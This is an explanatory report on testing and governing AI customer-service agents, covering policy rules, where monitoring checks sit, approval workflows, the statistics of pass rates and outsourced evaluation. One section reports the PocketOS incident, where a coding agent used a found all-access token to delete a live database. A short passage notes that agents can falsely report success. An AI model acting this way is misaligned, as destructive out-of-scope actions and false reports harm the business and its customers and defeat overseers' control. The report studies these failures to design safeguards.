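These totals have two problems for refunds. They cover a single session and at most 24 hours, so a $130 refund on Monday and another on Thursday would both pass. They can also block legitimate payments, because the transfer example counts authorised requests rather than completed ones. If the payment system declined a $130 refund and the agent tried again, a rule copied from that example would count $260.

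The total for an order should come from the payment records. The payment software could check the total, or the retailer could check it with custom code that runs before each tool call. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), AWS guidance reposted by HKU SPACE, describes the custom code option.

When an engineer adds or edits one of these history-based rules, AWS ends the sessions in progress, and new ones start with an empty history. A supervisor's approval from ten minutes earlier would no longer count, so it is better to make such changes when few refunds are open.

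On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of another service, Greenlight, which turns plain-language policies into exact rules and uses mathematical logic to check them (Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). Unlike ordinary tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try, Greenlight searches every possible order of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, according to the analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). Dickson considers this real progress but warns that proving mathematically that rules are consistent doesn't prove that they are right.

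AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a written requirement that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts below $500. The code would consistently refuse a refund of exactly $500. The retailer should therefore test its own limit at $199.99, $200.00 and $200.01.

### The agent that deleted a rental company's data

Rules on tool calls do little good if the agent can reach something important without using those tools. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of its systems for testing.

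The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file to send the delete command. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. The backups seemed to have gone too. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old, and Crane spent the next day helping rental businesses reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails.

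Railway recovered all the data after Crane wrote this account, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's own version of events. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate offsite copies for disasters.

A narrower token is the control that would most clearly have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation or environment. Abdelwahab writes that tokens limited to one project or environment did exist, but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. If the domains belonged to the live service, though, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database. A token that could only manage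 domains would have prevented the deletion either way.

Delayed deletion would have let PocketOS undo the agent's mistake, though not prevent it. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletion commands sent directly to its API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

The staging environment failed to protect the live data because the agent could find a credential that worked outside it. Written instructions failed as well. Crane quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so code that enforced that rule literally would not have blocked the deletion either. This is a good argument for blocking every action that no rule permits, because then nobody has to predict each harmful one. The agent later listed the principles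 it had violated, which Crane calls a confession, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

The retailer's equivalent of a narrow token is a credential that lets the refund agent read orders and request refunds but not change prices or delete customers. The test copy of the payment system should contain no live credentials. Refunds are harder to reverse than deletions, because once the money has reached a customer's bank, the retailer can only ask for it back. The payment system could hold each refund for an hour, which would give staff time to cancel a bad batch and make little difference to a customer who expects to wait several days.

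### How much of an agent's activity the checks cover

PocketOS's agent sent its command straight to Railway, so a policy engine that checked only the agent's listed tools would not have seen it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, published in November, measured this kind of coverage. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect, such as calling a remote tool, starting another program or opening a network connection. They then worked out which paths a check would cover from different positions:

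| Position of the check | Paths always covered, out of 15 | What the check can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | The full tool request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, remote and local | 3 | The full tool request |
| Inside the harness | 5 | Tool name, inputs and session |
| Core of the operating system | 13 | File names, network addresses and program history |

The table leaves out paths whose coverage depends on how a company sets up its systems. A check in the core of the operating system covers the most paths but gives the least useful information for business rules. It can detect that the agent has connected to the payment system but not that the agent asked for $260.

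Toyoda and colleagues also tested real products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source agentgateway, the harness Pi's own permission and policy checks, and ActPlane, which works in the core of the operating system. They ran a fixed script of 15 actions in Pi and repeated one setup in another harness, OpenClaw. A separate sensor recorded what happened, so the researchers didn't have to trust each product's log.

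Pi's permission checks and Microsoft's gateway together covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs. ActPlane covered seven of those eight and no tool calls. All three together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers didn't run that combination. Most of the products and research systems they classified enforce rules at positions with narrower coverage.

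The tests involved no model, and the script used only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the table depends on analysis. Seven out of 15 therefore doesn't estimate how much of a working agent's activity passes through a check. Coverage also varies with the job. A refund agent that has four tools and no command line does almost everything through tool calls, so a gateway can cover nearly all of its activity, but a coding agent like the one at PocketOS can run any command a developer can.

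Coverage alone is also not enough, because a check can apply a bad rule to an action it covers. Toyoda and colleagues cite only one published test of a rule-based monitor against attacks tailored to it. The monitor withstood the attacks, but they were all of one type.

### When the terms are vague or the records are wrong

The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda told CBINEWS that finance staff can set a refund cap, but a person must interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Code cannot determine whether a reply is misleading or a request is reasonable.

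Engineers often deal with a vague term by turning it into a field and having the rule check whether an order is marked "damaged: yes". If the agent fills in the field from a customer's photo, the rule is only as reliable as the agent's reading of the photo, although the log will show that an exact rule was applied correctly. For expensive items, the retailer could let only employees fill in the field.

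Code resolves conflicts between rules consistently, but not always as the company intended. The retailer has decided that damage overrides its sale rule. In AgentCore, though, bans override permissions, so if an engineer entered the sale rule as a ban, the agent could never refund a sale kettle that arrived broken. Greenlight checks a set of rules for conflicts and gaps, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026).

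Wrong records are harder to detect because the engine treats them as facts. Dickson points out that Greenlight's proofs assume tools report accurately, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". If a shop assistant has already given the customer $100 in cash without recording it, the retailer's engine will start from a total of zero. A wrong delivery date could also make it refuse a valid request, however many times the agent tried. Customers therefore need a way to reach an employee who can correct the record or override the rule, with the reason logged.

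### Approval requests that people still read

Companies often respond to these weaknesses by asking a person to approve more of the agent's actions. Wheatley reports that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation, because agents spend their time waiting for approval. Bellamkonda adds that people who approve every action start to miss things.

The number of refunds that need approval depends on the retailer's threshold. At two minutes per request, approving all 10,000 refunds a month would take 333 hours, roughly the work of two full-time employees. If 8% of refunds exceed $200, approving only those would take 27 hours. A supervisor who handles about 40 requests a working day can look at each order, but one who handles 250 will probably start clicking "approve" out of habit.

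An approval request that reads "Refund $260 for damaged coffee machine?" gives the supervisor only the agent's version of events. The request should also show the customer's own words and photo, what the order cost, any earlier refunds in the payment records, and the rule that caused the hold. The supervisor should approve it in a system where the agent has no permission to record approvals.

The retailer can measure whether supervisors are still reading the requests by adding a few test requests they should refuse, such as a refund for an item that isn't on the order. A high approval rate alone isn't enough to tell, because it could mean the agent is good or nobody is checking. If supervisors approve most of the test requests, the retailer should send them fewer requests, for example by raising the limit for types of refund they have almost never refused.

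### Dividing the work between code and guard models

The main reason to combine code and guard models is that they fail in different cases, and AgentCore already supports combining them. One of AWS's sample rules permits a transfer only if the running total is under a cap, a guardrail finds no account numbers in the request, and the user isn't in a blocked group. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that for some of these guardrails, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 and the rule compares it with a threshold. The combined rule can still block permitted actions because the score is a model's judgment, even though the threshold is exact.

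Code can also reduce a guard's false alarms by running it only on cases where the rule could be broken. An agent can break the rule about early promises only when a refund needs approval, and the policy engine identifies those refunds. Suppose 800 of the month's 10,000 refunds need approval and the agent promises the money too early in 30 of them. With the error rates from the earlier example, a guard that checked every refund would catch about 25 of the 30 and raise about 319 false alarms. If it checked only the 800, it would catch the same 25 with about 25 false alarms. This assumes that the guard is equally accurate on these harder cases, which the retailer would need to test.

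To settle the division of labour, the retailer could run the same agent on the same tickets under four arrangements: rules in the agent's instructions only, then with code added, with a guard model added, and with both. The tickets should include plenty of known violations and plenty of ordinary refunds. People who don't know which arrangement produced a result should decide whether the agent broke a rule. For each rule, the retailer would then calculate:

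Monthly cost = missed violations × harm of each + false blocks × cost of each + cost of running the checks + cost of the delay

The retailer has to apply the rates from the test to the number of violations and permitted refunds in a normal month. Running the checks also takes engineers' time to maintain the rules and supervisors' time to handle approvals, and that time may well cost more than the software.

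Code should enforce the $200 limit better than a guard unless the refund records are poor. If 20 refunds a month would break the limit, a guard that caught 82.2% of them would miss between three and four, which would cost roughly $900 a month at $260 each. Code with complete records would miss none. But if incomplete records led the code to refuse 300 valid refunds a month, and each took $3 of an employee's time to sort out, those refusals would also cost about $900 a month. The retailer could then keep the code and fix the records.

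The result for early promises is harder to predict. A guard could cost more than it saves if customers rarely rely on a careless phrase, and a prewritten message for every refund awaiting approval might prevent the problem without one. AgentCore's log-only mode lets the retailer run its coded rules in shadow mode too, before any of them can stop a refund.

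## How much testing is enough to choose a model and to deploy it

After a company has graded its runs, priced them and checked them for broken rules, it has to decide whether the top candidate is really better than the runner-up and whether it is reliable enough for live work. These are separate decisions, because the best candidate can still be too unreliable to use.

### How precise a pass rate is

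A pass rate is an estimate, because the retailer tests a sample of tickets rather than every request it will ever receive. If p is the pass rate and n the number of independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an agent passes 87 of 100 tickets, the margin of error is 6.6 points either way, so its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94%. Halving that margin takes four times as many tickets.

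A small test is useful when differences are large. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have obvious effects. The leading models usually differ much less. In Rippling's payroll tests, Opus 4.6 passed 91.0% of about 2,100 attempts and GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning passed 89.5%. If every attempt were independent, the margin of error on the 1.5-point difference would be 1.8 points, so Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 3.3 points better to 0.3 points worse.

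That doesn't prove the two are equal. If a 3-point advantage would be worth a lot to the company, it should test more. If not, it can choose between them based on speed or price.

### Why repeating a ticket adds less than a new one

The retailer learns less from running 40 tickets five times each than from running 200 different tickets once, because an agent that misreads the rule on sale items will probably fail the same sale ticket every time.

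In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Counting every run as a separate problem made the margin of error for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should have been. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to tell apart. Understating the error seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

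With N tasks and R runs of each, the uncertainty has two parts:

Variance of the pass rate = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance / R) / N

More runs reduce only the run-to-run part, while more tasks reduce both. If the retailer's tickets behave like those programming problems, running 40 tickets five times each gives about as much information as 50 independent results. At a pass rate of 87%, running each ticket five times instead of once cuts the margin from 10.4 points to 9.3, while running 200 different tickets once each would cut it to 4.7. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same formula and add that no number of repeats can correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. If the 40 tickets include no damaged items, repeating them won't show how the agent handles a cracked coffee machine.

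Repeats are still worth having when they are much cheaper than new tickets. From their results, Zhou and colleagues calculate the number of runs that gives the most precision for the money:

Best number of runs per task = 0.53 × √(cost of a new task / cost of a run)

If preparing a ticket takes ten minutes of staff time, which costs $5, and a run costs 6 cents, the answer is about five runs per ticket. This is only a rough guide for the retailer, because the 0.53 comes from one set of programming problems at one model setting. Two or three runs per ticket are enough to estimate how much the retailer's own results vary between runs, which is impossible with a single run.

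### Comparing candidates on the same tickets

Candidates that attempt the same tickets face the same mix of easy and hard ones, so the comparison can focus on the tickets where their results differ. Suppose A passes 87 of 100 tickets and B passes 80. Taken separately, their scores have margins of error of 6.6 and 7.8 points, so the ranges overlap. But if they pass 79 of the same tickets, then A alone passes eight, B alone passes one and both fail 12. The margin of error on the 7-point difference is then 5.7 points, so A is probably better. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.

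The same 7-point lead would be much less convincing if A passed 15 tickets that B failed and B passed eight that A failed, because the margin of error would be 9.3 points. The retailer therefore needs to calculate a margin for the difference itself, as *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does, instead of checking whether two separate margins overlap.

Repeats also help more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty between tasks. Run-to-run noise then makes up more of what remains, and repeats can reduce it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with 164 questions and models that score about 50%. Without pairing, a gap has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

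### Why the winner's score is usually too high

When a company tests many candidates and picks the highest scorer, that score tends to overstate the model's true pass rate. This was the problem with Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, and it also arises in a fair internal test. If ten candidates each had a true pass rate of 87%, and their scores on 100 tickets varied independently, the highest score would average about 92%. The retailer would then expect about 8 failed refunds in every 100 but get about 13.

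To avoid this, the retailer can use most of its tickets to narrow down the candidates, then run the best two or three on tickets it hasn't used yet. Only the scores on those new tickets should count in the final decision. If the engineers change the agent after seeing those scores, they need another set of new tickets for the next check.

### One model, two days, two scores

Rippling's published table gives Grok 4.5 a pass rate of 89.1%. When Rippling later tested Grok 4.6, it compared the new model's 85.9% with 87.3% for Grok 4.5. SaaStr explains that the 87.3% came from a different run on a different day, and advises comparing only results from the same run.

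Chance could produce a 1.8-point gap between two tests of 2,100 independent attempts. Chance is a less likely explanation if both tests used the same tasks, because the mix of easy and hard tasks would then be identical. Zapier reports that scores on its benchmark typically vary by no more than 1% between runs. Something else may have changed, such as the provider's servers, the hosted model or Rippling's own systems. Because unfinished attempts count as failures, a slowdown could lower a score even if the model's answers were just as good.

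Whatever the cause, the choice of baseline affects how much Grok 4.6 appears to have declined. The drop is 3.2 points from a baseline of 89.1% but 1.4 points from 87.3%, and the smaller drop could be chance. Speed was a clearer reason not to upgrade, as the typical response time rose from 71 seconds to 131.

The retailer should therefore rerun its current agent whenever it tests a new one, and alternate their runs so that a slow hour affects both. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) similarly keeps a separate reference for serving variability for each evaluation job. Alternating doesn't protect against every shared fault. Anthropic warns that several runs that fail because the test machine is short of memory are not independent evidence about the agent.

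### Succeeding on every attempt

An average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. If five customers send much the same request and the agent has an independent 90% chance of handling each one correctly, the chance that all five get the right result is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For k attempts at one task, each with the same success rate:

Chance of succeeding every time = (success rate)^k

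Real results usually fall less steeply, because some tasks are much easier for agents than others. An agent that always passes 90 of 100 tickets and always fails the other 10 has a pass rate of 90% both on one attempt and on five in a row.

The retailer can measure this by running each ticket more than k times. If k is five and the agent passes a ticket on eight of ten runs, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes. The estimate for that ticket is 56/252, or 22%. The retailer then averages the estimates over all tickets.

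Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested this on a large scale with 507 simulated business tasks, including retail refunds. Each model attempted every task 20 times:

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks solved on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance of solving every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them on all 20 attempts. Its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, while those of Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B were more spread out. Qwen solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but rarely solved one on all 20 attempts.

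Failures concentrated in one type of task are easier to manage than scattered ones, if the retailer can recognise that type. For example, an agent that always mishandles orders from other sellers can pass those orders to staff and handle the rest. When failures are scattered, the retailer can't tell in advance which refunds will go wrong.

The chance that one customer gets a correct refund is the pass rate on a single attempt, not the rate of success on every attempt, but the retailer needs both figures. Milletarì and Kundu treat single-attempt success as a central measure because users shouldn't have to ask twice.

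Papers use confusingly similar names for these measures. Li and colleagues and Anthropic write pass^k for success on all k attempts and pass@k for at least one success. Mehta uses pass@k for success on all of them. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@8 is 99.9% under Li and colleagues' definition and 1.7% under Mehta's. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls success on every attempt "Repeated-Run Success". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "outcome consistency" for a slightly different measure, which also counts an agent that always fails a task as consistent.

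It also helps to check which tasks the figures cover. Mehta reports that one agent succeeded on 70.3% of tasks in a single run but on 72.8% in all eight repeated runs. The second figure could not be higher if both covered the same tasks, but the repeated runs covered only a sample of 60 of the 300 tasks.

### READY: reliability with people checking some of the work

Few companies need an agent to work entirely alone. An agent with an 80% pass rate may be good enough if people check the results most likely to be wrong, depending on how well the agent identifies those results and how much the checking costs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, a method for deciding whether an agent is good enough, which the data and evaluation company Scale AI published in September 2026.

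The example is a medical audit. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that the record lacks the data or is medically ambiguous. It also states how confident it is. The test covered 16 agents and 750 cases with known answers.

The method has three stages. First, every agent completes every case without help, and a grader marks the answers. Next, the researchers look for the cheapest way to divide the work between the agent and human reviewers. They accept answers above a chosen level of confidence and send the rest to a person. Because the agent has already finished, they can try many confidence levels on the same saved results. For each level, they calculate:

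Reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate after review

Cost per case = cost of the agent's run + share reviewed × cost of a review

If each review costs the same, the cheapest level for a given agent is the one that meets the reliability target while sending the fewest cases to people. The researchers choose this level using half of the cases.

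In the last stage, they fix that confidence level and test it on the other 375 cases. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower end of the margin of error, not just the estimate, meets the target.

The target was 76%, slightly above the 75.7% that the best agents scored alone in the first half. GPT-5.4 scored 72.8% without help in that half and Sonnet 5 scored 72.5%, so they would look equal on a leaderboard. But GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of the fresh cases, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, whose stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. About 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

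Results on the second half of the cases also show that selection makes an arrangement look more reliable than it is. The researchers required each arrangement to beat its target by five points on the first half. Across a range of targets, 95% of the arrangements chosen this way then qualified on the second half, compared with only 46% of those chosen without the extra five points. GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target even with the extra five points. It needed review on only 10.9% of cases, and its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower end of its margin of error was 72.5%, below the 76% target.

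The human review is the weakest part of the evidence because no reviewers took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right, although the cases an agent is unsure about may be the hardest for people too. If they got only 80% right, the share of cases needing review to reach the 76% target would rise to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 68.8% for GPT-5.4.

The review share can also depend on how many different confidence values an agent gives. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five, and none worked as a cut-off, so people had to review every case. The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 narrows, to 41.6% against 46.9%, under a stricter definition of success that also rejects answers reached through a seriously flawed process. Chatrath and colleagues advise comparing agents over a range of targets instead of at one.

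The retailer could apply the method to refunds of $200 or less, if the agent states its confidence before it pays. Suppose the retailer accepts 75% of the agent's decisions, and 93% of those are right. Supervisors review the rest and get 95% right. Reliability is then 0.75 × 93% + 0.25 × 95%, or 93.5%. At 6 cents a run and $1 a review, the average refund costs 31 cents to process. If supervisors reviewed every decision, reliability would be 95% and the cost would be $1.06. The retailer should measure how often its supervisors are right before relying on these figures.

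### The case for live trials

Some practitioners trust live use more than any prepared test, because customers do things that test writers don't expect, such as changing their minds, sending blurred photos or asking about two orders at once. Anthropic recommends prepared tests but acknowledges that they can create false confidence if they don't match real use. Chatrath and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of cases they tested.

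Prepared tests can also fail a good solution. In a flight-booking test described by Anthropic, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An airline might well disagree, and a live trial would at least show how the airline and its customers react.

The objection to live trials is that the agent's mistakes harm customers. Live results are also harder to grade because nobody has written down the right answer in advance. An agent that wrongly reports success will appear to have completed the task until someone checks the payment records. The retailer can limit the harm by moving through three kinds of trial.

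A silent trial runs the whole agent in shadow mode, so it proposes what to do with live requests but can't pay anyone or send messages. Staff compare its proposals with what happened. This tests the agent on current requests without affecting customers, but it can't show how customers would have responded to the agent. For example, if the agent asks for a photo and the employee didn't, the real conversation no longer matches the one the agent would have had.

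A small release lets the agent act on a limited share of requests, perhaps 5% of refunds under $50, while staff check the results each day. The release can expose problems with real systems, such as a payment service that times out, and the retailer can stop it quickly. But if the agent gets only simple refunds, its success rate will look better than that of staff who handle everything else.

A randomised comparison avoids this problem by assigning similar customers to the old or new agent by chance. The retailer can then compare outcomes such as correct refunds, complaints and repeat contacts. It should assign whole customers rather than single messages, so that no one switches agents halfway through a refund.

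Such comparisons need a lot of traffic. If 10% of customers contact the retailer again under the old agent, the retailer needs about 3,200 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. At 10,000 refunds a month, that takes nearly three weeks if every refund is included. A company with 300 refunds a month would need almost two years, so it would have to rely more on prepared tests and reading individual cases.

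Live trials are better for discovering unexpected problems and measuring what customers experience, but the retailer shouldn't rely on them to find out whether an agent ignores the refund limit. It should use prepared tests to reject unsafe candidates, then a live trial to check whether the remaining one works as well as it did in the tests.

### Errors too rare to show up

Even all these trials together can miss a rare, expensive mistake. Suppose an agent has a fault that makes it refund a customer's entire order history once in every 20,000 requests. At 10,000 refunds a month, this would happen about once every two months. The chance of not seeing it at all is:

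| Test | Requests handled | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tickets | 400 | 98% |
| Small release | 500 | 98% |
| New agent's share of a randomised comparison | 3,200 | 85% |
| One month of full use | 10,000 | 61% |

A perfect record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The usual margin of error would be zero after 300 correct refunds out of 300, which is plainly wrong. A better rule of thumb for independent tasks is:

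Highest plausible failure rate after n tasks without a failure = 3 / n

If an agent handles 300 test refunds without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 failed refunds a month at a volume of 10,000. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 test refunds without a failure.

READY can add a limit on the size of losses, but this has the same problem. With 375 cases, the average loss in the worst 1% is estimated from about four cases. If that is too few for a useful answer, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting insufficient evidence instead of relaxing the limit.

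The retailer can find rare errors more efficiently by creating the conditions for them than by waiting for them to appear. Its engineers can write tickets with duplicate orders, failed payments and customers who share a name, then run each one many times. They can't test situations nobody has imagined, so the payment software should cap the possible loss whatever the agent does.

### When to test again

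A test result applies to a particular agent, set of tasks and way of working. Ameya Bhatawdekar of the evaluation company Braintrust points out in a 2026 talk, summarised by AI Engineer, that models change, users find new ways to use an application, and the underlying data changes too. Not every change requires new runs, however. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish between changes that need only a new calculation, those that need new grading and those that need the agent to run again. For the retailer, this means:

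| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| A provider changes its prices | Recalculate costs from the saved token counts. |
| Reviews become more expensive, or the reliability target changes | Use the saved results to choose a new level of human review. |
| The retailer corrects a grader | Grade the saved traces again, if they contain everything the new grader needs. |
| A new model, prompt, harness or tool | Rerun the tickets, with the current agent alongside. |
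| The refund limit rises from $200 to $300 | Update the affected tickets and rerun them. |
| The retailer starts selling furniture | Add furniture tickets and run them. |

A price cut may still lead to a new test if it makes a model that was too expensive attractive. A rule change requires new runs even if the payment software enforces the limit, because the agent also has to explain the limit correctly and ask for approval when needed.

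To test small changes, the retailer can keep a set of tickets that its agent should nearly always pass and run the full set after each change. One failure doesn't prove that the change made the agent worse. If the agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 100 tickets, it will fail at least one in 63% of runs of the full set. The engineers should repeat the failed ticket several times with both the old and new versions. They should also repeat it after a repair because, as Vercel notes, one good manual test can't show that a fix worked.

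Running the same set every week can also reveal unannounced changes to a hosted model. The retailer should add tickets from recent failures and new kinds of request. When it changes the set, it should first run the current agent on the new version to get a new baseline for comparison, since a lower score may only mean that the tickets are harder.

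## Running the arena in-house or through an outside service

Once the retailer knows how many tickets and runs it needs, it has to decide whether to have its own engineers build the arena or pay a company that specialises in testing models.

An in-house arena can run the agent on copies of the retailer's order and payment systems, with the same permissions and the same rule on split refunds. The tickets and grading criteria stay private. The criteria record in detail what the retailer counts as good service, so competitors could learn from them. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. The retailer also keeps its tests if a testing company closes. Yupp, which like Arena collected public votes on AI models, shut down in March 2026 after raising $33 million, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard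 everyone uses* (2026).

An outside service saves labour and brings grading methods already tried on other benchmarks. It can also add a new model soon after release, even if the retailer's engineers are busy. It has less reason to favour the current agent, too. Engineers who have spent five months fitting instructions to one model, as Rippling's did, may find it hard to judge a rival model's first failures fairly.

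### Building a benchmark with Optima

Artificial Analysis launched a service of this kind, Optima, in August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Optima* describes three ways to build a benchmark:

- Upload an existing test set, or import traces from Arize, Braintrust or Langfuse.
- Install an add-on that builds the benchmark from a coding environment and earlier sessions in it.
- Describe the job and supply example inputs and outputs, from which Optima drafts the tasks.

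The user then chooses criteria-based grading by one model or pairwise grading by a panel of models. For pairwise grading, the user first picks the better answers in a sample, and the panel applies those preferences to the remaining tasks. The results show cost and time per task beside the score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Optima*, a company can also enter its own agent over a web connection, so the retailer could test its whole harness.

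Artificial Analysis describes the score on questions with known answers as "deterministic", but a model still checks the answers. The retailer should calibrate that model against its supervisors, as it would its own grader. Someone also has to review the drafted criteria, because Optima has no information on whether the $200 limit covers each payment or each order unless the retailer supplies that rule.

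Optima's main selling point is its seller's claim that a company can find an equally good alternative at a tenth of the cost or time per task. The launch post lists questions that early testers asked, including which model could cut a finance agent's costs tenfold, but gives no answers. The product page has a sample leaderboard, which is only illustrative, and even there the savings are less than tenfold. Claude Fable 5 scores 60 at 18 cents per task, Kimi K3 scores 57 at 4 cents and Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 50 at 2 cents. Switching from Fable to Kimi would cut the cost by a factor of 4.5 and lose three points, while switching to Flash would cut it ninefold and lose ten. How much a company saves depends on the model it starts with, so one that already uses a cheap model has little left to save.

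### When ranked companies are also customers

Arena sells evaluations based on its public users' votes. The company, then called LMArena, launched the service as AI Evaluations in September 2025 for AI developers and other businesses. Customers receive an analysis of how a model performs with those users, samples of the feedback so that they can check it, and agreed delivery dates. By June 2026, annualised revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web.

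These votes would help the retailer find a model whose replies people like. But they come from the general public rather than refund supervisors, and they can't show whether an agent asks for approval. A private arena would suit the retailer better. Zhang's *LMArena* describes it as a separate, secure copy of the platform where a company's own experts judge its tasks. *Investing in LMArena*, by the Arena investor a16z, lists private arenas for regulated industries among Arena's plans.

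Zhang also points out a conflict of interest. Arena's easiest way to make a profit is to sell to the laboratories whose models it ranks, which could tempt it to favour its largest customers. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* raises the same question about money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Arena says money can't affect its public ranking. In Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says companies can't pay to add a model to the leaderboard or remove one. Outsiders can check some of this, because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* commits the company to publishing its ranking code and part of its data. Arena also finishes every test it starts on a publicly available model and releases the score, so a customer can't hide a bad result.

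The rules for unreleased models are looser. A developer can test several variants privately, withdraw them, and receive conversation data for improving its models. Every developer can do this, so it doesn't amount to selling a better rank, and Zhang gives no example of such a sale. But it lets developers tune their models to Arena's voters, for example by learning that voters like long answers with headings. Latent Space's summary describes Arena as "immune to overfitting" because its conversations are always new, but new prompts only stop developers from memorising answers.

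The retailer should therefore ask any outside evaluator which of the candidates' makers also pay it.

### Everyone who may receive one refund ticket

Suppose the retailer uses an outside service to test Claude, GPT and an open model that a hosting company runs. The ticket about the cracked coffee machine could reach all of the following:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The retailer's engineers | The original message, photo and order record |
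| The evaluation service | The ticket as uploaded, or a trace that contains it |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and the hosting company | The ticket and the tool results |
| The guard model's supplier | Each message and action that the guard checks |
| The trace store | Every model call and tool result |
| The grading model's supplier | The ticket, the reply and sometimes the trace |
| Supervisors or outside reviewers | The replies and the order details |

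If each of these suppliers is a separate company, that makes seven outside companies. Outside reviewers, a panel of graders or a cloud platform would add more. The harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so three candidates that each make three runs of five calls would send the customer's message to their suppliers 45 times.

If the retailer sells to people in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to her ticket. Under Article 5, the retailer may use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it collected the data for. It may use no more data than it needs and must not keep the data in identifiable form longer than necessary. Article 28 requires a contract with every company that processes the data on the retailer's behalf. That company may act only on the retailer's documented instructions, needs authorisation before it passes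 the data to another processor, and must delete or return the data when the work ends. If the customer has a right to erasure and uses it, Articles 17 and 19 require the retailer to delete her data and tell the recipients, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The retailer therefore needs a list like the one above before the first run. Other countries and some US states have their own rules.

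### Four ways to protect the customer, and what each one costs

The retailer can remove the customer's name, address and card number before anyone tests an agent on the ticket. Software finds most such details, but a person should check the free text, where a customer may mention an illness or a neighbour's name. Removing details also makes the task easier or even impossible. For example, if "NAME" replaces the customer's name, the ticket no longer tests whether the agent can tell two people called Maria Lopez apart. If the retailer instead replaces the name with a code it can reverse, the GDPR still applies because the retailer can identify her.

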